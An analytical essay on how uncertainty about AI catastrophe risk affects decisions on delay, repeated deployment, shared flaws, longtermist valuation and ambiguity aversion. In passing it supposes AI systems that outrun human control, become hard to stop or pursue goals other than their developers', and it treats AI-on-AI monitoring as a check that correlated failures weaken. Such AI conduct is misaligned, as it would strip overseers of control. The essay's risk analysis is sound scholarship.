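Waiting is less attractive if someone else may deploy first. Suppose delay loses 1 unit of value, so that if the company waits to learn which world it is in, the expected value is 4.5 units instead of 5.5. A rival may deploy a similar system in the meantime, but won't if the company deploys now. If the rival's system is equally safe, its deployment is worth +2 to society before subtracting the loss from delay, and the company should wait as long as the chance of the rival deploying is below about 71%. If the rival's system is 1.5 times as risky, its deployment is worth −3, and the company should wait only if that chance is below about 29%.

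The case for waiting is stronger for a regulator who can restrain every developer than for one company acting alone. Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Koh and Sanguanmoo include a foreign rival outside the regulator's control, and Gan includes one only through the 12-month deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A rival might speed up if it saw the leader pause, or it might agree to pause too.

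Some precautions don't require a delay. In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. With most of the extra safety work done early, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. In both cases, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Moving computing power this way leaves far more risk than a year devoted to safety research, but it gives a rival no extra time.

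### Evidence that only stronger systems can provide

Waiting may also teach people little if the useful evidence comes from more capable AI. In the two-world example, suppose the company can run the 80% accurate test, which is worth 1.7 units, only if it first builds a stronger system in its laboratory. If building that system adds a tenth as much risk as deployment, the expected loss is 1 unit, so the test is still worthwhile. If it adds more than about 17% as much, the test is not worth running.

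A similar trade-off affects when to pause for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause is most effective at the beginning, where it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. But early research may be less productive, and some of its lessons may not apply to later systems. If productivity triples over the 18 months and half of the earliest lessons no longer apply by the end, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, while pausing immediately lowers it to 30%.

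Choosing the best month therefore gains only about 3 percentage points, while an immediate pause gains about 45. Waiting too long is more dangerous. In the main scenario at full speed, three-quarters of the total danger (the sum of the monthly chances) comes in the last three months. After about month 16, a pause that puts no extra computing power into safety would increase the risk, because the laboratory would be operating an already dangerous system during the pause.

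## What changes when the same risk is run many times, or the stakes vary with it?

AI companies release one system after another, and each release may carry much the same unknown risk. Suppose the company in the two-world example plans ten deployments, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in one world and a 19% chance in the other. The average of 10% is enough to evaluate the first deployment alone, but not the whole series.

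### Ten deployments

If the risk is known to be 10% each time, the chance of getting through all ten deployments without a catastrophe is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65.1%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% every time or 19% every time, the chance of getting through all ten is 90.4% at the lower risk and 12.2% at the higher. These average 51.3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 48.7%.

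The gap is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards. The average height of several points on such a curve is greater than the curve's height at their average position. The chance of surviving ten deployments, (1 − p)¹⁰, bends upwards when plotted against the risk p. Lowering p from 10% to 1% adds about 56 percentage points to the chance of survival. Raising it from 10% to 19% removes only about 23 points, because a company that runs a 10% risk ten times has already lost most of its chance of survival.

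If the failures are survivable, the company can have more than one, and the average number is the same in both cases. But they cluster when the risk is uncertain:

| Failures in ten deployments | Settled 10% | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 51.3% |
| One | 38.7% | 18.8% |
| Two | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Three or more | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 |

With the even split, the company is more likely to have no failures, but also twice as likely to have three or more. If every failure does the same damage, the spread again doesn't affect the expected damage. The spread does matter if three failures are more than three times as bad as one, perhaps because they would bankrupt an insurer, or if the first failure ends the series.

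In the second case, the spread can reverse a decision. Suppose each deployment brings 8 units of benefit instead of 12, and a catastrophe loses 100 units and rules out any further deployments. One deployment is worth −2 units whether the risk is a settled 10% or evenly split between 1% and 19%. Committing to all ten is worth −13 units at a settled 10% but +8 with the even split, because at 1% the company will probably collect the benefit ten times, while at 19% it can lose the 100 units only once. The company would still be accepting a 48.7% chance of catastrophe, so this result depends heavily on the loss from a catastrophe being no larger than the benefit from about a dozen deployments.

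People make the mistake of ignoring uncertainty about the probability when they extend short forecasts over long periods. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes taking an expert's credence in nuclear war next year and applying it to each of the next hundred years as if it were a known chance. At a fixed 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%. In a model that starts at 5% but lowers the estimate with each peaceful year, that chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war within a century is 76% if the annual rate is fixed and 57% if it is uncertain.

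### What a safe record shows

The company's own estimate should fall in the same way. After ten safe deployments, its credence in the 1% world rises from 50% to 88%, because such a record was much more likely in that world. The risk of the next deployment is then about 3.1%:

| Safe deployments so far | Risk of the next one, settled 10% | Risk of the next one, even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
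| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.3% |

These figures are hazard rates, meaning the chance of catastrophe in a given period, or here in a given deployment, if none has happened before. The last column falls even though the systems are no safer, because the company becomes more confident that the risk is 1% rather than 19%.

In *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions*, Kaplan and Garrick (1979) applied this reasoning to trains carrying spent nuclear fuel. They found that the history of shipments made it highly unlikely that radioactivity escaped as often as once in a thousand trips. For illustration, if the rate were that high, 3,000 shipments would have about a 5% chance of all being safe. But a clean record is much weaker evidence against lower rates. Ten AI deployments have a 90% chance of all being safe if each carries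 a 1% risk, and a 99% chance if each carries a 0.1% risk, so ten safe deployments barely help to tell these two risks apart.

It is harder to say whether a safe record is evidence about the risk when a failure would have killed everyone who could observe it. Some researchers have argued that estimates of natural risks are biased because survivors can observe only a past they survived. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* describes their argument that if humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, then any humans will find such a period in their past, whatever the true rate of impacts. They conclude that anyone who estimates the rate from those years must correct for the bias.

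In the working paper of the same name, Thomas argues that this effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. His first reason is that, on standard Bayesian views, what people should believe depends on the evidence they actually have. Suppose a patient thinks her chance of dying in an operation is equally likely to be 1% or 90%. If she wakes up, she should be about 91% confident that it was 1%, even though she could not have observed her own death. Ten safe deployments are evidence for the 1% world in the same way.

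Selection matters more when someone picks out a clean record after the fact. If a hundred companies each made ten deployments, each with a 19% risk of a survivable failure, about twelve companies would have no failures, and a regulator who heard only from those twelve would underestimate the risk.

A more serious doubt is whether the next deployment resembles the last ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk. One commenter on the nuclear war post points out that most of Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe this century comes from AI. The commenter regards AI as a step risk, so thinks it would be a mistake to extend Ord's figure to later centuries.

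In Gan's scenario for the pacing of AI development, both kinds of danger grow with capability. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to about 70% a month. A safe first year would then be only weak evidence about the final months. It would be evidence about them only because of something the early and late systems had in common, such as a training method that either does or doesn't give AI systems the goals their developers intended.

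### Flaws that developers share

Several developers can also run the same unknown risk at once. In Howard's example of a group of nuclear power plants, when one plant fails, the probability that a second will fail can rise significantly, even if the group as a whole has a low probability of failure. This is because the first failure is evidence about what Howard calls the definitive number, which applies to every plant in the group.

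Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a type of reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year, and 10% confident that a design flaw makes it 1 in 1,000. Their overall estimate for each reactor is about 1 in 9,200. If one reactor fails, their confidence that the flaw exists rises to 92%, and their estimate for every other reactor of that type rises to about 1 in 1,100.

AI developers who train their systems in similar ways may share a flaw that none of them knows about. Suppose five developers each plan one deployment, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% for all of them or 19% for all of them. If the first has a failure that people survive, the estimated risk for each of the others should rise from 10% to 18.1%. That exceeds the 12% decision threshold in the deployment example, so the other four should hold back. If each developer's risk were instead known to be 10%, the other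 four would learn nothing from the failure and should go ahead. Whether a regulator should stop the other companies after one has an accident therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty they share.

A shared flaw makes at least one failure less likely but several failures together more likely. With five developers, the chance of at least one failure is 41% if the risk is a settled 10% and 35% under the even split. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000 in the first case and about 1 in 8,100 in the second. Howard's analysis shows that, in general, the probability of any given number of failures in n trials depends on the averages of the unknown probability, its square, its cube and so on, up to its nth power.

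Uncertainty about failure rates can make layers of protection less safe. Suppose a company uses a second AI system to monitor the first, and harm occurs only if both fail. If each has a known 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of harm is 1%. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% for both or 19% for both, the average is still 10%, but the chance of harm rises to about 1.8%, because the average of the squares is higher than the square of the average (Jensen's inequality).

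Repeated exposure also matters for proposals to cap risk. Gan describes a suggestion from the AI Futures Project that a government should cap the existential risk each leading company creates, for example at 1% a month. If three companies stayed at this limit for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe over those 54 company-months would be 41.9%. If the monthly risk were instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the chance would be 34.9% if all three companies had the same rate, and 39.6% if their rates were independent.

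The government would lose this apparent gain if it applied the cap to the assessors' latest estimate. Every safe month would lower the estimate, and the companies could then build more dangerous systems until it returned to 1%, which would bring the total back to 41.9%.

### Risks that last for centuries

Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate greatly affects the chance of surviving over long periods. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. If the risk is known to be 10%, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the chance is 18%, almost entirely because the risk might be 1%. On average, humanity completes 9 centuries in the first case and about 52 in the second.

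A comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post about how much weight to give the future, draws a general lesson from the climate economist Martin Weitzman. The average rate used to discount distant benefits should be close to the lowest plausible rate, because possible worlds with high rates soon contribute almost nothing. In the example, after enough centuries the chance of survival is half what it would be if the risk were known to be 1%.

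This matters to longtermists, who think that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Christian Tarsney, 2023) compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries. A later event, such as a different catastrophe, may wipe out any lasting benefit from reducing existential risk. In the model where people go on to settle space, reducing existential risk has the higher expected value only if the rate of such events is below about 0.0135% a year.

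Uncertainty about this rate strongly favours longtermism. In the space model, people settle an expanding sphere, so the resources available to them grow roughly with the cube of time. If value grows this way without limit, its expected total is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the annual rate. A rate ten times lower therefore makes the future 10,000 times as valuable in expectation. Someone with 99% credence in one rate and 1% credence in a rate ten times lower should value the future about 100 times as highly as someone certain of the higher rate. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it relies heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

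The philosopher David Thorstad uses hazard rates to argue in the other direction. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20% and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%.

If an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk but doesn't affect later centuries, it raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, since people would have this century as well as the future after it. The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the action prevents more of it, but surviving is worth less because the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

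In Thorstad's simple model, uncertainty about r doesn't affect the value of removing a fixed fraction of the risk. It does affect the value of removing a fixed number of percentage points, because that value is proportional to 1/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.01 centuries if r is known to be 10%, but about 0.05 centuries under the even split.

Thorstad mainly challenges holding both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He thinks the best way to reconcile these beliefs is to believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.1 centuries.

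He doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon, but he can't dismiss the possibility just because he finds it unlikely. Someone who gives the short dangerous period only a 10% chance should count that possibility as adding 1.6 centuries to the value of the action, far more than the simple model gives.

Critics make a similar point about constant rates. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, cites the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year for extinction risk and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity should expect to survive about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. If the two figures are equally credible, the expected survival time is 5,500 years, but using the average rate gives only about 1,800.

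### Losses that vary with the risk

Stakes are correlated with risk when the losses or benefits tend to be larger, or smaller, in worlds where the risk is higher. Thorstad's simple model is an example. If the 1% and 19% are lasting risks per century, extinction this century would lose 100 centuries' worth of value in the first world and about 5 in the second. The expected loss from this century's risk is therefore one century's worth of value in each world. Multiplying the average risk by the average loss would instead give more than five centuries' worth.

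The correct formula is

expected loss = average risk × average loss + covariance of risk and loss

The covariance measures how much the risk and the loss vary together. To calculate it, we multiply each world's difference from the average risk by its difference from the average loss, then average the results across the worlds. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 units in the 19% world and 50 in the 1% world. The average risk is 10% and the average loss is 125, so their product is 12.5. In the 19% world, the risk is 9 percentage points above average and the loss is 75 units above average. In the 1% world, both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.09 × 75, or 6.75, and adding it to 12.5 gives an expected loss of 19.25. If the losses were reversed, the covariance would be −6.75 and the expected loss would be 5.75.

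| Loss in the 1% world | Loss in the 19% world | Expected loss | Value of deploying for 12 units of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 19.25 | −7.25 |
| 200 | 50 | 5.75 | +6.25 |

The average risk and average loss are the same in every row, but the company should deploy only in the last row. Unlike the effects of repetition, this effect applies even to a company that will deploy once and learn nothing beforehand.

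It isn't obvious which row describes AI. If AI systems quickly outrun human control, a catastrophe may be complete, whereas if progress is slow and failures are visible, people might contain the damage and recover. Losses would then be larger where the risk is higher. But if AI is dangerous because governments and companies handle new technology badly, the risk from other technologies may also be high, which would leave people with less of a future to lose, as in Thorstad's simple model.

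With AI, high risk now might also not mean high risk later. Some people argue that advanced AI would end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single authority able to manage other risks. If only very powerful AI could do this, and very powerful AI is also the hardest to control, the future at stake would be largest in the high-risk worlds. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises questions about AI that he thinks he can't settle in one paper.

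### Is more dangerous AI also more beneficial?

The benefits of AI may rise with its risks too, because the abilities that would let an AI system design medicines or run a company would also make it harder to stop. In Gan's model, the quality of the services that customers get from a given amount of computing power rises tenfold over the scenario, while the danger also rises steeply. Gan assumes both increases rather than estimating them from data.

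A riskier AI system can also be less useful, as when it misunderstands what people want or pursues something else. If the two worlds differ mainly in how well AI systems follow their developers' intentions, the safer world will also have greater benefits. The riskier world will probably have the greater benefits if the main difference is in how capable the systems are.

For a company that has to decide now, this correlation makes no difference as long as the benefits arrive whether or not there is a catastrophe. If deployment brings 4 units in the 1% world and 20 in the 19% world, the average benefit is still 12 and, with a fixed loss of 100 units, deployment is still worth +2. But the correlation has a large effect on how much the company should pay for a perfect test of which world it is in:

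| Benefit in the 1% world | Benefit in the 19% world | Value of deploying in each world | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | +3 and +1 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | +11 and −7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4 | +19 and −15 | 7.5 |

When the more dangerous AI is also much more beneficial, the company should deploy whether the risk is high or low, so learning the risk wouldn't change its choice. Research that measures only the danger of AI systems is most useful when the safer systems are also more beneficial.

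### Where would action work?

People who want to reduce the risk also need to know how well their efforts would work in each world. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk in the 19% world and nine tenths of it in the 1% world. It would then reduce the risk by 1.9 percentage points in the first and 0.9 in the second, an average of 1.4. Multiplying the average risk of 10% by the average reduction of one half would wrongly give 5 points. If the programme's effects in the two worlds were reversed, it would reduce the risk by an average of 8.6 points.

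The direction depends on why the risk is high. If AI is dangerous in the 19% world because the technical problem is hard, a given amount of research will probably remove a smaller share of the risk. Thorstad considers a similar worry that cutting the risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But if the risk is high because hardly anyone has tried to reduce it, the first serious efforts may remove a large share. And in the 1% world, companies may be about to fix the remaining problems anyway, leaving little for an extra programme to do.

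Gan's model shows how much can depend on this choice of assumptions. It links the unknown productivity of safety research to the overall risk in two ways. In one version, the dangers that AI systems would pose without any safety research are the same whatever the productivity, so less productive research makes full-speed development riskier and extra research less effective. In the other version, Gan adjusts those dangers so that full-speed development always has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Low productivity then makes the risk harder to reduce but doesn't change how large it is at full speed.

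Most of the risk that a safety programme could remove is in the 19% world. Eliminating the risk in the 1% world would lower the average risk by only half a percentage point, and removing just over 5% of the risk in the 19% world would lower it by as much. People choosing between programmes should therefore usually prefer those that would help if the problem turns out to be hard, even if they would help only a little. That preference is weaker if there is less to lose in the high-risk world. If a catastrophe would lose 50 units there and 200 in the 1% world, a programme would have to remove about 21% of the risk in the 19% world to do as much good as eliminating the risk in the 1% world.

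## Is it rational to dislike unknown odds?

Someone who maximizes expected utility considers two gambles equally good if they have the same stakes and the same expected probability of winning, even if she knows much less about the odds of one. But many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, even if they have no idea which way it leans. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. If it is reasonable, someone split evenly between a 1% and a 19% risk of catastrophe may have reason to act differently from someone sure the risk is 10%, even when both must choose once and can't learn anything first.

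### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms for expected utility nor want to. In a version of one such situation on the economics website EconPort, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

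Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that a third of the balls are red, whereas the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. But if one bet wins on red or yellow and the other wins on black or yellow, many of them choose black or yellow, because they know that 60 of the 90 balls would win.

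No set of credences fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should have a higher credence in red. But someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should have a higher credence in black, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets. Caution about money can't explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that an outcome common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg nevertheless thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly. In his account, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst.

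### Unknown odds and compound gambles

In the two-world example, the person has a credence in each world, so her situation is closer to a two-stage gamble than to a bet on an urn she knows nothing about. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested whether people who dislike unknown odds also have trouble with two-stage gambles whose odds they know. He offered 142 people at the University of British Columbia bets on four urns, each containing ten balls, with each ball either red or black. In the first round, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in the second, 38 others could win $20.

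| Urn | Number of red balls | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | 0 to 10, each number equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | 0 or 10, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Participants picked a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. The computer then generated a random offer. Participants sold the bet for that amount if it was above their price and kept the bet if it was below. Someone who maximizes expected utility has no reason to name a false price under this procedure.

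Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give exactly a 50% chance of winning. They differ only in the spread of the possible probabilities, which is zero for urn 1 and as wide as it can be for urn 4. Someone who combines the two stages correctly should therefore give all three the same price. Halevy found that the people who did so were almost exactly the people who didn't mind unknown odds:

| | Same price for urns 1 and 2 | Different prices for urns 1 and 2 |
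|---|---|---|
| Same price for urns 1, 3 and 4 | 22 | 1 |
| Different prices among urns 1, 3 and 4 | 6 | 113 |

If the two traits were unrelated, the top left cell would hold four or five people instead of 22. Seventeen of the 22 priced every urn at exactly half the prize, perhaps only because half is an obvious number to pick. The association remained when Halevy left those 17 out.

Halevy's data give some support to the natural reading that ambiguity aversion is a mistake in calculation, since participants who had taken an advanced mathematics course were more likely to price every urn at half the prize. But the groups were small, and he concluded only that a theory describing how people respond to unknown odds should also describe how they misjudge two-stage gambles. People also misjudged these gambles in different ways. Fifty-eight participants fitted a theory in which people value urn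 4, which has the widest spread, as highly as urn 1, which has none. Another 58 fitted theories in which the price steadily rises or steadily falls as the spread grows.

*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) makes it harder to attribute ambiguity aversion entirely to poor arithmetic. Most of its subjects, who included policy makers as well as students, combined the two stages correctly when the probabilities were objective and simple enough. Ambiguity aversion was much more strongly linked to how they handled two layers of uncertainty when the second layer was subjective. An even split between two theories of AI is also subjective, so people might treat it differently from urn 4 even if they can do the arithmetic.

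### Maxmin and the smooth model

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits Ellsberg's choices, maxmin expected utility. A person who follows it has a set S of probabilities that she takes seriously, and she values each option using whichever of them makes that option look worst:

V(option) = minimum over p in S of [(1 − p) × N + p × C]

As before, N is the option's utility without a catastrophe and C is its utility with one. If a catastrophe would reduce utility by 100 units and S contains the probabilities 1% and 19%, the expected utilities are −1 and −19, so running the risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of 19 units. In Ellsberg's urn, if her utility is proportional to money, she values the bet on red at $33 and the bet on black at $0. She values "red or yellow" at $33 and "black or yellow" at $67, so she chooses red in the first case and "black or yellow"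 in the second, which are the common choices.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that also uses the person's credence in each world. She works out the option's expected utility in each world, applies a function φ to each result, and then takes the weighted average:

V(option) = q₁φ(U₁) + q₂φ(U₂) + …

Here U₁ is the expected utility in the first world and q₁ is her credence in that world. If the graph of φ is a straight line, she ranks options by their expected utility. If φ is concave (its graph bends downwards), a bad world lowers the total by more than an equally good world raises it.

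Take φ(u) = −exp(−0.1u). The expected utilities of −1 and −19 become −1.105 and −6.686, which average −3.896. To turn this back into units of utility, we find the certain loss that gives the same value, which is 10 × ln(3.896), or 13.6. The same method gives the value of deploying the AI system that brings 12 units of benefit:

| Rule | Loss, settled 10% | Loss, even split | Value of deployment, even split |
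|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 10 | +2 |
| Smooth model | 10 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Maxmin | 10 | 19 | −7 |

All three rules agree when the risk is known, because there is only one probability to consider. With the even split, a company that follows either of the newer rules would hold back.

The 0.1 in φ measures how much the person dislikes the spread. If it were 0.01, the loss would be 10.4, and if it were 1, the loss would be 18.3. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion. The rules also treat unlikely worlds differently. If the person had only 1% credence in the 19% world, the expected loss would be 1.2 units and the smooth loss 1.5, but the maxmin loss would still be 19 as long as she kept 19% in her set.

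Neither rule is equivalent to using a higher credence in catastrophe. Suppose the event is an AI accident that people survive. Someone using the smooth model would pay 6.4 units for a ticket worth 100 if the accident happens and 86.4 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't. These prices add up to 92.8, although the two tickets together are certain to pay 100. A credence of 13.6% would explain the price of the second ticket, but it would make the first worth 13.6 instead of 6.4.

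### Which possibilities should count as worlds?

The smooth model's result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, because the spread of candidate probabilities depends on which facts she imagines learning. The table divides the possibilities into the 1% world and the 19% world. If she instead divides them by whether a catastrophe happens in the coming century, the candidate probabilities are 0% and 100%, and the smooth loss is 77 units. If she doesn't divide them at all, the loss is 10 units.

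Expected utility is 10 whichever division she uses, but someone using the smooth model needs a reason to stop at a particular level of detail. The reason can't be that she might suffer the −19, because that number is an expected utility, which nobody experiences.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms and study a case that gives such a reason. In this case, a person believes that enough data would reveal the true probability law. If people draw a ball from an urn and replace it many times, the draws would reveal the proportions of the colours but not the colour of the next ball, so the natural worlds are the possible proportions. This doesn't carry over easily to an AI catastrophe, which nobody can observe repeatedly. A person might instead use the worlds that safety research could distinguish, but then better instruments could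 make her more averse to the same risk before she had learned anything from them.

### When choices come in sequence

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable only because each is considered on its own. They adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained. People who judge an event less likely than one of its special cases are usually embarrassed when they see the mistake. Ellsberg's bettors often stand by their choices, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask what those choices commit the bettors to when they receive information between decisions.

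With the urn that has 30 red balls, a maxmin bettor values "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $33. Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses between them, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance that it is red is between a third and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and two-thirds, depending on what the urn contains. Red has the better worst case, so she will pick "red or yellow", the bet she valued at $33 at the start. If she foresees this, she would pay up to $33 not to be told.

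The change of mind happens because yellow was a hedge. Fewer yellow balls in the urn means more black ones, so "black or yellow" has known odds even though neither colour does on its own. Learning that the ball isn't yellow removes the hedge. Under Good's theorem, someone who maximizes expected utility and trusts herself to use free information correctly would never pay to avoid it.

A variation adds a sunk cost. The bettor can first pay $20 for a $100 prize if the ball is yellow. She then hears whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black for a $100 prize. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on red, which she values at $33. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, because she then wins on black or yellow. She values this plan at $47 after subtracting the $20, so she pays.

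Suppose the ball isn't yellow. If she keeps to her plan, she bets on black, though she would have bet on red had she not spent the $20. Yet the urn, the news and the remaining prizes are the same in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it irrational to let a sunk cost change her choice. If she abandons the plan and bets on red, she has in effect paid $20 for "red or yellow". At the start, she would have valued that deal at $13, less than the $33 at which she valued not paying.

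She could avoid the conflict by revising her beliefs to support her original plan. If she had paid, she would stop considering the compositions of the urn that make black a bad bet, and if she hadn't, she would keep them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and paying $20 is not evidence about the urn.

Maxmin can also make useful research look worthless. A perfect test that reveals which world is actual is worth 3.5 units to a company that maximizes expected utility. A maxmin company that considers every weight on the 19% world possible would hold back without the test, for a value of zero. With the test, its worst case is to learn that the 19% world is actual and hold back, which also has a value of zero, so the test is worth nothing to it. Under the smooth model with the φ above, the test is worth about 4.1 units.

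Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit misapplied. Outside laboratories, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it is wise to avoid bets one doesn't understand. But Halevy's participants chose which colour to bet on, so nobody had an obvious way to rig the urn against them. They could even have chosen by tossing a fair coin, which would have made their chance of winning exactly 50% before the toss, whatever the urn contained.

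The habit would still be useful to a regulator who hears from a company that the risk of its AI system is "somewhere between 1% and 19%". The company may have chosen that range to make the system look harmless, which gives the regulator a reason to put her expected credence above the 10% midpoint. She would then be more careful just by maximizing expected utility, without also needing to dislike unknown odds.

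### Why keep more than one credence?

Defenders of these rules can reply that expected utility requires a credence even when the evidence doesn't support one. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys work on beliefs that a single probability distribution can't express.

The same difficulty arises in the two-world example. A person who has no idea which world she is in might give them equal weight and arrive at 10%. But suppose she notices that the 19% world comes in two versions, one in which AI systems speed up AI research gradually and one in which they do so suddenly. If she now gives all three descriptions equal weight, the average rises to 13%, which is above the 12% threshold, so the company should hold back. The decision has changed only because she described the same possibilities in more detail. If she has no evidence for either set of weights, it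 seems more honest to allow both.

In a 2009 *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that this exposes a real weakness in the Bayesian method, because it doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They credit the early work on ambiguity with raising the question. But their original objection still holds. A person may lack grounds for any particular credence and still be better off choosing one than following a rule under which she pays to avoid information.

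Both approaches therefore depend on how a person describes the possibilities. Under expected utility, the description can affect the credence she starts with. After that, dividing a possibility into finer ones doesn't change her choices, as long as she divides its existing credence among them. Under the smooth model, the description can still affect her choices after she has fixed all her credences.

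The bettor could also stay consistent over time by choosing a complete plan at the start and committing herself to it. If she plans to bet on "black or yellow" whatever she hears, the news can't hurt her and she has no reason to pay to avoid it. Commitment doesn't remove the sunk-cost pattern, since she would still bet on black only if she had paid the $20. She can say that the payment gave her the yellow prize, which together with black formed a bet with known odds. Whether this justifies her choice depends on whether a prize she can no longer win should affect it. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that it shouldn't, but anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices has already rejected that principle.

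If she can't commit herself, she could restrict the set of probabilities she uses. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin is consistent over time if the set is "rectangular", meaning that any probability she allows for a piece of news can be combined with any probability she allows for an event given that news. In the urn, the chance of yellow can be anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, and if the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red can be anywhere from a third to 1. A rectangular set would have to include the case where the chance of yellow is 0 and a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red, which would make all 90 balls red.

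With this larger set, the bettor values "black or yellow" at nothing and "red or yellow" at $33. She therefore chooses "red or yellow" both before and after the news, and she no longer wants to avoid the news. But this consistency requires her to ignore the fact that exactly 30 balls are red, and she no longer makes one of the two choices the theory was meant to explain. She would also need a different set if the news were whether the ball is black, instead of whether it is yellow.

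Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposes that people without definite probabilities should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Whether a choice is robust depends on the other options available, so he thinks people can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. He therefore gives up the idea that ambiguity aversion is a fixed taste, like a dislike of losses.

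### A set of credences without weights

Much of the dispute depends on whether the person has weights for the different possible probabilities. In the two-world example she does, because she has 50% credence in each world. The average of 10% already reflects everything she believes about catastrophe, so it is hard to see what a further penalty for the spread would correct. She is like someone betting on Halevy's urn 4, where few people would defend paying less once they had seen the calculation.

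Someone who says only that the risk is between 1% and 19%, and won't say that any part of that range is more likely than another, has a set of credences. She can't average them or use the smooth model, because both require weights that she says she lacks. Maxmin is only one of several rules that don't require weights.

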